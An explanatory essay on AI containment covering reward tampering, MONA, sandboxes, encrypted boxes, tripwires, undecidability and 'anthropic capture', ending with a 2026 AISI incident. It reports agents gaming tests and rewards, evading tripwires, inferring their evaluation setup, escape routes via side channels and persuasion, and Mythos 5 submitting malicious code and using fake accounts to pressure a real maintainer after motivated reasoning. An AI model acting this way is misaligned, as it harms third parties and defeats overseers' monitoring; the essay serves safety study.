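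The agent could still change rules inside the room. If a string of text overwrote the reward in memory, as the 1,001st pull of the cord overwrote the lamp's brightness, the agent could receive a reward of 1 at every step until the episode ended. A world model that predicted this would still meet the definition of benign, because the influence never leaves the room. The design calls for a formally verified operating system, and the proof assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer. If that assumption failed, the agent might stop doing useful work, and it would have a strong reason to keep the operator away from the button.

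### Short horizons in trained models

BoMAI is short-sighted by definition. Developers who train a neural network can shorten its horizon only indirectly. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed that this can fail even in a tiny game. At each step the learner cooperates or defects. Cooperating lowers its reward by half a point now and raises it by one point at the next step. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0$, it should always defect. Yet in three of five runs, a Q-learning agent went on cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. Because it usually repeated its last move, it mostly saw cooperation paired with a reward of 0 and defection with −0.5, so its estimates favored cooperation.

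Simpler learners defected as intended until the researchers added an outer loop that periodically replaced the worst performers with copies of the best. The loop could select for cooperation even though no single learner looked ahead. This matters for containment because developers who keep whichever version of a model has done best over many episodes are running such a loop. Moving the learners between copies of the game, so that none benefited from its own investment, largely restored the short-sighted behaviour, but this method did not work well in a simulated news service.

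An agent that cares only about the next step may also be useless. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by having an overseer supply the foresight. At each step, training rewards the agent for the immediate result plus the overseer's approval, which reflects how useful the action seems for the rest of the task. The approval must not depend on what happens later. The agent then has an incentive to influence the current reward and approval, but none to set up a trick that increases its reward at a later step.

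The team at Google DeepMind tested this on three tasks. In one, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write correct but trivial tests that almost any code would pass. When trained with MONA, it scored lower on its own tests and higher on a hidden set of good ones. In another task, the model summarised loan applications, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and then used the summary to decide on the loan. Nationality perfectly predicted the correct decision, and ordinary training taught the model to signal it through tone, describing the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. The model trained with MONA did not use nationality.

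The third task was a version of Armstrong's block-pushing world with two boxes, in which blocking the camera let the agent score twice. An agent guided by approval and optimising one step at a time pushed in one box, as intended. As the researchers lengthened the horizon, the agent began to block the camera, much as Armstrong's planner did at greater planning depths.

MONA depends heavily on where the approval comes from. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decisions of a frozen copy of the loan model, the hidden signals returned, because the summaries could influence the copy. They also consider letting the agent finish the task in a simulator and approving whatever turns out well there. With a perfect simulator, this would create much the same incentives as ordinary training. An imperfect simulator would at least not reward tricks that rely on real-world features it lacks.

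In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced the ideal overseer in the block world with one that had to learn what to approve. The first two rows below come from the original team's data.

| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, best learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

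The last agent never cheated, but it rarely did anything useful. It trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so Heath can't tell whether longer training would have produced a competent agent or a cheating one.

Farquhar and colleagues expect the method, even with good approval, to miss brilliant plans that no overseer would recognise, such as the move that baffled experts when the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. In 2025 they advised developers to rely on better monitoring for the systems of the time. MONA also removes only the incentive that reinforcement learning creates, so a model that has picked up long-term aims elsewhere might still pursue them.

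It also does not prevent cheating that takes a single step. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend making each step small enough for the overseer to judge accurately. A coding agent can edit a test file with one command, so the overseer would have to recognise that command as cheating and withhold approval.

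## Isolating the computer that runs the world

A coding agent can edit a test file only if it has access to the file. Designers could therefore secure the software and hardware that run the agent's world without changing its goals or horizon. They could prevent the agent from changing the world's rules, or ensure that any changes it makes cannot cause harm outside. The stop button and the sealed room already depend on this kind of protection.

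### What leaks out and what leaks in

Chalmers called the ideal version a "leakproof singularity", a virtual world whose laws prevent anything done inside it from affecting anything outside. "Singularity" here means runaway growth in machine intelligence as AI systems design better ones. *The leakproof singularity*, Wood's report of the 2009 talk, adds that Chalmers thought the most likely route to such intelligence was simulated evolution, which needs a simulated world anyway.

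When he published the argument in 2010, he concluded that a perfect seal is impossible, or at least pointless. An AI that affects nobody is useless, so people must at least watch it, and what they see affects them. They can also open the world, for instance by connecting it to the internet, and much of the benefit of a very capable AI might come from doing so. An AI that can talk to them can offer to cure diseases and save people who would otherwise die within months. An AI that can't talk to them but has read human writing could model its observers and behave in whatever way would get them to let it out.

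Chalmers therefore wanted to stop information from leaking in as well. But people design the world, and a clever inhabitant can infer something about them from the design. He advised removing quirks and hints of a designer, but expected a superintelligence to find some anyway. Even without hints, it could plan for the possibility that somebody had built its world. He concluded that a superintelligence that wants to leave a virtual world almost certainly will.

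Today's AI agents can already learn a lot from inside a sandbox. *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes a 2026 experiment in which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked OpenClaw, an open-source coding agent, to find out how and why it was running. The researchers initially blocked all outside network access except a link to language models. The agent still identified the institute, worked out an operator's full name, and reconstructed a timeline of research from a list of over a thousand model names. The researchers hardened the sandbox after each round, but the agent repeatedly found other ways to recover the same information. Removing every detail might not help either, because an empty environment also suggests a test. Because the researchers told the agent to look for this information, the experiment measures what it could find, not what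 it would have looked for unprompted.

Chalmers still recommended building AI in virtual worlds. He thought it reasonable to expect an initial period in which people could study early systems without giving them any control over the outside world, whereas an AI in a robot body could act on people from the start. Operators can also slow a simulated world down, which he preferred to switching it off because ending it would be a form of genocide if its inhabitants were conscious. If the systems turned out well, the operators would lower the barriers in stages, beginning with limited communication.

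The plan depends on knowing when the initial period is about to end. Chalmers suggested that the time to decide might be when the inhabitants start designing systems as intelligent as themselves. That seems late, because an inhabitant that understood its position would have reason to hide such work.

His argument also treats every leak alike. A single score and a week of conversation both let information out, but the conversation gives an AI far more opportunity to influence people. For systems short of superintelligence, the amount of information that gets out and what the barrier depends on both matter a great deal.

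### Barriers and what they rest on

AI Engineer's *Sandboxes and execution isolation* defines a barrier's trusted computing base as every hardware, firmware and software component that has to work correctly for the barrier's policy to hold. If an operating system keeps the garden's agent away from the count of wet plants, the base includes that operating system, the processor and the memory.

Extra barriers help less than they seem to when they rely on the same underlying system. Three independent barriers that each fail once in a hundred attempts would all fail together once in a million. But if all three run on one operating system, and a flaw in it defeats them together once in a thousand attempts, they will all fail at least that often. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes a standard model from accident research that treats safety layers as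 slices of Swiss cheese with moving holes. Eventually the holes line up and let an accident through, though perhaps not within the system's lifetime. The paper also describes how organisations with good safety records become complacent and drift from their written procedures.

The simplest barrier is a separate computer with no network connection. It blocks every network route, including those the operators haven't thought of. This works only if nobody plugs in a cable, the hardware has no hidden radio, and whatever people carry in and out is harmless. It also prevents the agent from doing any useful work that needs a connection. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) describe the extreme case of an AI in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves, and point out that complete isolation could mean giving up the AI's benefits too.

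Separate hardware can also protect the reward channel. If a second machine counts the wet plants and receives only the agent's view of the board, the agent can no longer overwrite the count by stepping off the edge. But the bucket still works, because it makes every plant look wet in the view the second machine receives. Waiting in the corner also works, because the operators still restart the garden. Isolation prevents rule changes that exploit a flaw in the machinery, but not lawful ones.

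Formal verification can remove such flaws without a second machine. Engineers state precisely what a program may do and prove that it does nothing else, whatever its input. If they tried to prove that the faulty lamp program never writes outside its log, the proof would fail at the 1,001st pull, and they would find the mistake before any agent did. A successful proof would cover every sequence of actions the agent could take, so they would not need to prove anything about the agent itself. Verification takes skilled labour and limits what the program can be. Alfonseca and colleagues note that these methods suit only highly restricted classes of program, such as train scheduling. A small verified barrier around a large unverified simulator may be realistic, but the simulator could still contain flaws that let the agent change its world's rules.

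Such proofs are about a mathematical model of the computer. Let $m$ be the contents of memory and $x$ the agent's next action. The proof assumes that the next contents are

$$m' = f(m, x)$$

and establishes that $m'$ always stays within a permitted set. A physical computer also has a temperature, gives off radio waves, and holds small electric charges that can disturb neighbouring memory cells. Let $h$ stand for all of that. The real machine behaves more like

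$$m' = g(m, h, x), \qquad h' = k(m, h, x)$$

The theorem is about $f$, so it applies to the machine only where $g$ gives the same answer, and engineers have to measure the hardware to find out where that is. The two differ in a row-hammer attack, which works through $h$ using only instructions the model permits. Even if $g$ and $f$ always agreed, $h$ could carry a signal out of the building, because the theorem places no limit on it. Engineers can add temperature or timing to the model and prove more, but the larger model will also leave something out. An agent may not need to understand the omitted physics to use it. Blind variation and a score were enough to produce the evolved circuit that worked as a radio receiver.

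### Running the AI under encryption

Christiano's *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2010) proposed running the AI under fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process data that it can't read. The proposal was meant to deal with physical effects that nobody has modelled. Computation gives off heat and radiation, and Christiano thought it hard to say what a superintelligence could do with them. Gentry's *Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data* (2010) presents this encryption as a way to have someone else process your data without giving them access to it.

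A toy version with whole numbers illustrates the principle. The secret key is an odd number $p$. To encrypt a bit $b$, which is 0 or 1, pick a random $q$ and a small random $r$ and compute

$$c = pq + 2r + b$$

Anyone who knows $p$ can decrypt $c$ by dividing it by $p$: an odd remainder means 1 and an even remainder means 0. With $p = 1001$, a 1 might be encrypted as 7,014 and a 0 as 12,022. Their sum is 19,036, which leaves a remainder of 17 and decrypts to 1. Their product leaves a remainder of 70 and decrypts to 0, which is 1 times 0. A computer can add and multiply these numbers without access to $p$, and any computation of fixed length can be built from additions and multiplications of bits. However, the remainders grow during the computation, and the result becomes unreliable once one would exceed $p$. Gentry was the first to find a way to keep them small however long the computation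 lasts.

In Christiano's scheme, the computer runs an encrypted AI, and the computer's heat and radiation depend on the encrypted numbers. If the AI's thoughts detectably changed that heat, somebody could use the heat to tell the encrypted AI from an encrypted harmless program, which would break the encryption. The scheme therefore replaces a question about unknown physics with one about codebreaking, which cryptographers have studied for decades.

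The AI writes its answer in encrypted form, and the operators then destroy the AI. The computer runs an encrypted test on the answer, and the operators decrypt a single bit, pass or fail. In Christiano's example, the answer is the program of a second AI, and the test checks whether that AI is certifiably friendly. If the second AI passes, the computer runs it under encryption and the operators decrypt only its output. Commenters doubted that anyone could write such a test, and a defender of the scheme agreed that its weak point was the test rather than the quarantine.

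The quarantine itself assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are too hard for any feasible computation. Nobody has proved this, and relying on it is unusually dangerous when the opponent is a superintelligence. The secret key must also stay out of reach, and computations that use it give off radiation too. Christiano suggested doing these computations on a quantum computer or shredding the key. *Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy*, a follow-up from December 2023, favors schemes whose secrecy doesn't depend on the attacker's computing power, but they run only on quantum computers.

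The known encryption schemes were very slow in 2010, though Christiano expected them to improve. A worse problem for a constructed world is that the operators couldn't watch it. They would see only encrypted numbers, and each scene they decrypted would open a channel from the AI to them. Encryption also doesn't protect the world's own rules. The faulty lamp program behaves the same when encrypted, so the lamp still sticks after 1,001 pulls. The agent could still tamper with its reward, and the operators would be less likely to notice.

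### Narrow channels and tripwires

Operators can limit how much an AI can tell them. Christiano's sequel, *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010), imagines a brilliant and hostile genie in a bottle that can speak only through a filter, which its owner can set up however they like. If a question has exactly one correct answer and a program can check it, the filter can release that answer and suppress everything else. The genie then chooses only whether to answer. If $N$ answers would pass, it can send up to $\log_2 N$ bits by choosing among them. It has no such choice when asked for the prime factors of a number in increasing order, but it can send about 20 bits when asked for a bridge design if a million designs would pass.

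Alfonseca and colleagues mention an AI that may answer only yes or no. Each answer carries one bit, but 20 answers can form more than a million sequences, and a single false "yes" about whether a drug is safe could kill people. Limiting the AI's output this way relies on the filter working and on the AI having no other way to send information, such as varying how long it takes to reply. It also suits only questions whose answers can be checked. People build constructed worlds to study questions such as "How does this agent treat its neighbours?", and no filter can verify the answers to those.

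A tripwire automatically ends a run when something looks wrong, such as an implausibly high score. In the garden, even with perfect watering, the chance that all ten plants stay wet through a step is at most $0.97^{10}$, or about 74%. The chance of 50 perfect scores in a row is then at most $0.74^{50}$, roughly one in four million. A tripwire that stopped the run after 50 perfect scores in a row would catch an agent sitting under the bucket and almost never stop an honest one.

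The tripwire also makes tampering less worthwhile. In the earlier example, an agent that could write any number into its reward had good reason to risk shutdown even if its chance of success was below one in a thousand. If a tripwire ended every run in which the reward exceeded 1 per step, the agent would again need about an 89% chance of success over 1,000 steps to justify the risk. This seems a large benefit for a check that takes only a few lines of code.

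An agent can get around a tripwire by tampering moderately. If it stepped off the bucket's square before every 50th step, it would keep almost all of the extra reward. The tripwire also has to read the score from somewhere the agent can't reach. The camera in Armstrong's block world was part of a tripwire, and the robot defeated it with an ordinary push. Where nobody knows the highest score possible without tampering, a real breakthrough can also set off the tripwire, because its score looks implausible too. And if developers retrain agents that trip the wire, the agents may learn to avoid tripping it, as happened with the tampering detector in REALab.

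### Whether a program can test for safety in advance

It would be better to examine each AI before running it and run only the harmless ones, but Alfonseca and colleagues prove that no algorithm can correctly judge every program.

The argument starts from the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program, with a given input, will ever finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this correctly in every case. If one could, somebody could write a program that uses the algorithm to predict whether the program itself will finish, and then does the opposite. It would run forever if the algorithm predicted that it would finish and stop if the algorithm predicted that it wouldn't, so either prediction would be wrong.

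Now suppose there were a checker, $\text{Harm}(R, D)$, that always finished and correctly reported whether program $R$ with input $D$ would harm people. Take any program $T$ and input $I$, and write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs $T$ on $I$ and then does something harmful. It reaches the harmful part only if $T$ finishes, so

$$\text{Harm}(\text{HaltHarm}, (T, I)) = \text{true} \iff T \text{ halts on } I$$

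The checker would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no such checker can exist. To apply this result to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that it could simulate any program and that it takes the state of the world as input.

This rules out a perfect judge of all programs, but not a box. They call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it when there is reason to predict harm and otherwise lets it act. Most people would call a machine contained if it is never connected to anything, but it fails this definition because it is not allowed to act even when acting would do good. The proof depends on a perfect box, because running $T$ must be harmless. They justify this by saying that a Turing machine, the idealised computer in Turing's proof, is isolated from the outside world.

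A checker can also get around the theorem by rejecting any program it cannot confirm is harmless. It could require each program to come with a proof of harmlessness and run only those whose proofs it can verify. Verifying a proof always takes a finite time. The checker would reject many harmless programs, but it would never run a harmful one, provided its designers had defined harm correctly.

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, makes a similar reply. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Likewise, engineers need to understand only the program they intend to run, and they have already proved that an operating system is correctly implemented. Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated this and answered that a machine able to help with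 epidemics or poverty couldn't belong to such a restricted class of programs. CSER replied that even an AI that surpassed people at everything they do wouldn't need to run arbitrary programs, but conceded that complex systems may still be unpredictable in practice.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, propose building an AI only from parts that have the desired property and combining them only in ways that preserve it. An ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and similar steps, so it always halts. If its input has $L$ bits, one could in principle check all $2^L$ possible inputs. Since that would take far too long, they suggest running a "judge" program on each output and replacing any output it rejects with a harmless default.

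Real computers have finite memory, so a checker could in principle determine whether a program halts by watching it until it stops or repeats a state. This is impractical because a machine with $M$ bits has $2^M$ states, which is more than $10^{2400}$ for a single kilobyte. The checker would also need a much larger computer, which would in turn need a larger one to check it.

The rule fits a single pass through a language model better than it fits an agent. An agent can write and run programs that never finish, even though it produces each output in a fixed number of steps. Operators can make every program halt by setting a time limit, such as an hour, but the judge must still determine whether the program will do harm within that time. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining the judge is the main practical difficulty, and this seems a more serious obstacle than Turing's theorem.

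Others have extended the impossibility argument. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* uses Turing's result and Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which concern truths that a formal system can't prove, to argue that any AI expressive enough for general intelligence will behave in undecidable ways. Haider, who includes full predictability in complete control, lists incomputability among five limits that make such control unattainable. Isolation is meant to work without full predictability, so these arguments bear more on approving an AI for release than on containing it.

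### How developers isolate agents in practice

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, describes three designs. A container separates a group of programs from others on the same computer, while a virtual machine imitates a whole computer with its own operating system.

| Product | Boundary | What the agent could damage | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai | Temporary container on Anthropic's servers | The container | No lasting workspace or access to the user's files |
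| Claude Code | Sandbox on the user's computer, with no network access by default | The local workspace | The user has to judge technical requests for exceptions |
| Claude Cowork | Virtual machine on the user's computer | The folders the user shares with it | It has to start a whole virtual machine, and security software can't see inside |

Stronger isolation sometimes makes an agent more useful. Claude Code originally asked permission for most actions, and users approved about 93% of the requests while paying less attention to each. Adding a sandbox cut the requests by 84%, because the agent could act freely inside it.

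Anthropic gave up some isolation in Cowork to make it more reliable. In the first version, the entire agent ran inside the virtual machine as an ordinary user, with no indication that it was in a sandbox, so the product was unusable if the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic therefore moved the agent's decision-making outside and kept only the code it executes inside, much like Chalmers's world whose minds run separately from its physics. Anthropic considers the loss of security minimal because the virtual machine still controls which files and networks that code can reach.

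Anthropic found that widely used isolation software, which attackers have tested for years, held up well, while the parts it had built itself were the weakest. This is a concern for constructed worlds because a simulator is usually custom software. Outsiders often can't judge the rest of the barrier. Willison (2026) praised Anthropic's account but complained that sandboxing products rarely have documentation thorough enough to show how far to trust them.

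The virtual machine that contained Cowork also kept out the security software that companies use to monitor their computers. Administrators can collect event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring. This problem is worse for operators of a constructed world, because they built the world to watch what happens inside it.

AISI left a barrier open for a different reason. According to its *Incident Report*, it used virtual machines to separate agents from its other systems during cybersecurity tests, but gave the agents internet access because a capable human attacker would have it. In 2026 several organisations, including AISI, reported that agents under test had taken actions their operators did not intend. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by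 1 October AISI could resume most of its evaluations. It had tightened controls on internet access, reassessed how it designs tests, and added real-time monitoring, a kind of tripwire that tracks actions instead of scores. AISI still allows internet access for realism, but its researchers now have to justify turning it on.

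## Leaving the agent unsure which world is real

A sandbox offers no protection once the agent escapes, but one proposal is meant to keep working after that by leaving the agent unsure whether it has escaped. The agent may continue to behave well in the real world if it suspects that this is another constructed world, run by people who will punish it for seizing power.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this idea "anthropic capture" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. "Anthropic" here refers to reasoning about one's own position as an observer, not to the company. Habdank (2026) summarises Bostrom's version in *A testable framework for AI alignment*: an AI with modest, easily satisfied goals that thinks it may well be in a simulation might behave in ways it expects its simulators to reward. The simulators don't have to exist for this to work.

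### How much doubt is enough

Let $p$ be the probability the agent gives to being in a simulation. Suppose good behaviour yields $g$ in either world. Defection, such as seizing control of the reward channel, yields $D$ in reality and nothing in a simulation, where the operators end the run. The agent behaves when

$$g > (1-p)\,D, \quad\text{or}\quad p > 1 - \frac{g}{D}$$

If good behaviour yields 0.9 and successful defection yields 1, the agent behaves well whenever it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it is in a simulation. If they yield 1 and a million instead, that chance must be above 99.9999%.

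The first agent already has nine tenths of everything it could get, so a small risk of losing that outweighs the chance to gain the last tenth. The same is true of an agent in the tomato garden that wants its ten plants wet. Honest watering keeps at most 9.7 of them wet on average, so a suspicion of just over 3% that its world isn't real could be enough to deter it from defecting. But an agent that wants as many wet plants as possible, and could cover the world's farmland with a billion of them, would defect unless it thought the chance that its world was real was less than about one in a hundred million.

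Doubt about which world is real could also restrain the agent that Cohen and Hutter worried about, which already receives full reward but would seize resources to make that reward slightly more secure. In the earlier example, the extra protection added 0.9 points to an expected total of about a million. A one-in-a-million suspicion that its world is constructed would outweigh that gain. But few useful tasks give an agent full reward for honest work.

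The formula also assumes that the agent values what it gets in a simulation. An agent that cares only about the outermost world loses nothing by defecting in a simulation, so it can plan as if its world were real. Hibbard's test agent, by contrast, cares only about its simulated world.

Designers might promise the ambitious agent a million for passing the test. If it believed them, the threshold would fall from 99.9999% to about 50%. They could make the promise credible by giving such rewards in earlier simulations, where a large number is as easy to give as a small one. That might work for an agent that wants numbers, but not for one that wants real farmland.

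### Simulations inside simulations

An agent might doubt its world more if earlier worlds had turned out to be false. *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a way to create this doubt. Developers train an AI in a small simulation, release it into a larger one, and repeat the process a few times. When they deploy it, the AI may suspect that the real world is another simulation. According to the page, senior people at AI companies have raised this idea, but it probably won't help.

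A simple rule of probability, due to Laplace, gives a rough idea of how much doubt the scheme could create. If an agent starts with no opinion about how often releases are genuine, and then sees $n$ false ones in a row, it gives the next release a probability of

$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}$$

of being false. Ten false releases bring this to 92%, which is far more than the easily satisfied agent needs. The agent that could gain a million would need nearly a million false releases. In another version, designers would persuade the agent that the stack of simulations never ends. That avoids the counting, but the agent would have to take their word for it.

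The rule also wrongly assumes that the agent learns nothing else from the false worlds. Each one would show it what its designers' simulations look like, so the scheme would train the agent to recognise them.

### Signs that a world is real

*If Anyone Builds It* gives three signs by which an AI could recognise reality. One is that reality is large and detailed enough to explain where the AI came from. It contains evolved primates who could plausibly have built an AI, and far more computing power than the AI needs to run. The laws of a computer game such as Minecraft could not have produced such an AI.

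A simulation can easily imitate part of this. Language models in a simulated office already find files about the company that made them, and mentioning a data centre takes only a sentence. A working data centre is harder to fake, because if the agent orders a long calculation and can check the answer, somebody has to do the calculation.

The second sign is how the world responds to superhuman acts. Suppose a superintelligence makes a brilliant stock trade, and people respond with a billion trades over the next day. Operators could easily invent a billion foolish trades, but according to the site, it is implausibly hard to fake how a whole market of human minds would react to a move no human would have made.

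Leaving the agent unsure which world is real seems the best of the three approaches. Rosas and colleagues proved that a much smaller world can be indistinguishable from a full one, but only if its designers know how the full one responds to every action. Nobody has yet seen how markets or governments respond to a superintelligence, so designers could not copy that response from experience.

The third sign is that reality is the first world whose simple laws also explain the AI itself. Chalmers noted that the inhabitants of a typical virtual world can't find the machinery of their own minds there, but a deployed AI can find the machines that run it. Designers could add copies of those machines to a simulation, but the copies would have to respond correctly if the AI examined or altered them.

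A convincing sign that a world is real could quickly undo the effect of the nested worlds. After ten false releases, the agent puts the odds that the next world is false at 11 to 1. If it then sees something a thousand times as likely in reality as in a simulation, the odds fall to 11 to 1,000, a probability of about 1.1% that the world is false. Even the agent that needs only a 10% suspicion to be deterred would then defect.

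### What the simulators might want

Even an AI that remains unsure has to guess what its simulators would reward. According to the site, there is no reason to expect them to favour humans. An AI could just as easily imagine simulators who would be upset if it didn't kill people as simulators who would punish it for doing so. Habdank cites the economist Robin Hanson, who argued that people who may be living in a simulation should live more for today, try to be more entertaining and care less about others.

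To see how this affects the decision, let $p_A$ be the probability of simulators who pay $g$ for good behaviour and nothing for defection, and $p_B$ the probability of simulators who do the reverse. With $p = p_A + p_B$, the agent behaves when

$$(p_A - p_B)\,g > (1-p)(D-g)$$

If the two kinds are equally likely, the left side is zero. The agent then defects whenever defection yields more in reality, however strongly it suspects a simulation.

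Habdank, an engineer at the technology company DXC, tries to fill this gap by giving the simulators a purpose. In a worldview called Simulation Theology, our universe is a training run. An "optimizer" outside it uses human lives as data to train a model of human intelligence, much as engineers use thousands of simulated robots to train the program for a physical one. If people died out, or lived uniform or coerced lives, the data would be worthless and the optimizer might end the run, which would also end the AI. The optimizer also sees everything the AI does, so the AI gains nothing from deception.

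Habdank's condition for deterrence is

$$pqL > G$$

Here $p$ is the AI's confidence in the worldview, $q$ is the chance that a harmful plan triggers an intervention or ends the run, $L$ is how much the AI values the run's continuation, and $G$ is what it expects to gain. If $p$ is 1% and $q$ is 10%, $L$ would have to be more than a thousand times $G$.

Habdank replies that the AI can't tell how much harm the optimizer tolerates, so it can't treat any harm as safe. But an unknown $q$ could still be small. As Habdank acknowledges, human history contains a great deal of harm that did not end the run, and an AI could take this as evidence that a little more would not end it either. The deterrent works much better against wiping out humanity, because on this worldview that would leave the run without a purpose.

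The larger difficulty is $p$. Habdank rejects lying to the AI, and wants developers to tell it that they constructed the worldview and that nobody knows whether its premise is true. The AI would then know that its makers chose a human-loving optimizer because believing in one would restrain it. Their choice gives it no evidence that such an optimizer is more likely than one with other preferences. The risks Habdank lists include the AI losing the belief, deciding that suffering is useful training data, or appointing itself the optimizer's enforcer. For this reason, the design relies first on the AI coming to value human flourishing, and uses the threat only as a backup.

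Habdank reports no experiments, so there is no evidence for any of this yet. Habdank proposes comparing a model trained on the full worldview with eight others, including one trained on an irrelevant cosmology of the same length, one that learns only that an observer sees everything, and one that learns the same conduct as plain rules. If the plain rules worked as well, Habdank would prefer them. Researchers could try a first version of this comparison immediately by putting each text in an existing model's instructions.

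Habdank relies on the tendency of some models to behave better when they suspect they are being tested. A tendency to behave worse under the same suspicion may have contributed to an attack on a real person.

### When an agent takes reality for a test

In July 2026, AISI was testing whether AI agents could retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The agents had internet access, and AISI had switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking. After noticing unusual data transfers, AISI found that agents had taken unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. It counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. This incident was separate from the break-in at Hugging Face.

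UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst case. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project run by someone unconnected to the test, and created fake accounts to pressure that person into accepting it. The maintainer did not accept the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of its 43 runs. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

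Mythos 5 had called the people it targeted "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. An agent that cared about not harming strangers would need to be very sure that its targets were simulated before attacking them. Suppose an attack gains the agent 1 point if the target is simulated and loses it 100 points if the target is real, while holding back scores 0. Attacking is then worthwhile only if the agent is more than 99% sure that the target is simulated.

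### Telling the model that the target was real

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind AISI's article, describes a test of whether better information would have stopped the attack. During a long task, a model periodically replaces its record of events with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones, and added up to 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test and that the internet was real.

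With each edited summary, they had the model continue its task while a simulator with no internet access invented the responses. Separately, they used the same summary to ask the model directly about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But even with all 16, it continued the attack or prepared to in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs. Five of the six other models in the main comparison also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that a real person would be harmed. The sixth, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked.

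Some of Mythos 5's reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated were very poor. In 90% of its answers about whether the maintainer was real, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the project. Many human programmers keep such a file, so it should barely have changed the odds that the maintainer was simulated. In about a third of the answers, it argued that the exercise had to be solvable and that the maintainer must therefore be a planned part of it. This assumes that attacking the maintainer was the intended solution. Sometimes it even treated the year, 2026, as a sign that the world was artificial.

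Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suggest that training may have rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion lets them finish the task. Their evidence for this explanation is indirect because they had no access to the details of Mythos 5's training.

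### What the replay reveals about the model's beliefs

When the researchers supplied the missing facts about the maintainer in the replay, Mythos 5's answers changed but its attacks did not. This counts against the most innocent explanation, that the model mistook a person for a character and would otherwise have stopped. Adding an instruction made far more difference, which suggests that the model's conduct depended more on what it thought the task allowed than on whether anyone was real.

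A model may give one answer to a direct question and work from a different assumption in the middle of a long task, so we can't conclude that the model knew it was attacking a real person and didn't care. In many runs it may not have considered the matter at all. Across the models, only 11% to 57% of runs with attacks included any written reasoning about real-world harm. Järviniemi and colleagues quote one replay in which Mythos 5 noted that it was on the public code-hosting site GitHub and that another user there was real, but still presumed the situation was staged.

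The replays were also simulations, so Mythos 5's attacks there could not have hurt anyone. If it suspected that it was in a simulation, it was right. In fewer than 10% of runs on a related set of 100 invented scenarios, it wrote that its tools' responses were fabricated, but models don't always write down what they suspect. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their main replay results because it so often suspected a simulation. Anthropic had already examined separate incidents in which it told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the real internet.

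Anthropic capture works only if the agent's doubt comes from evidence and then guides its actions. An agent that reasons as Mythos 5 seems to have done could choose an action first and then adopt whichever belief permits it. It might decide that a person is simulated when it wants to attack, and that the world is real when it wants to keep what it has taken. Training it to doubt its world would give it more excuses, which may also mislead its overseers. Anthropic found that one of its monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in an earlier incident, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified.

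It also matters whether the agent suspects that its own conduct is being tested or only that its world is fake. In the 100 scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, and its reasoning raised the possibility that its conduct was being tested in only 2%. Later Claude models suspected such a test much more often and tried to deliver the code in 1% of runs or fewer. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether those models had better values or were just better at noticing the test. Astra correctly wrote in 89% of runs that its tools' responses were fabricated, and still tried to deliver the code in 32%. Making an agent suspect that its conduct is being judged may also make it suspect that its victims are imaginary.

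Anthropic's published principles for Claude take the opposite approach. They allow the model to point out that it may be in a test, but advise it "to behave as if the consequences may be real" (quoted in cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). A model can follow this advice and still take part in simulated attacks, provided it attacks only the targets its operators have authorised. An agent that did this reliably would not need to know which world it was in. Mythos 5 usually held back when the summary of its own work included an instruction not to attack, but not always.
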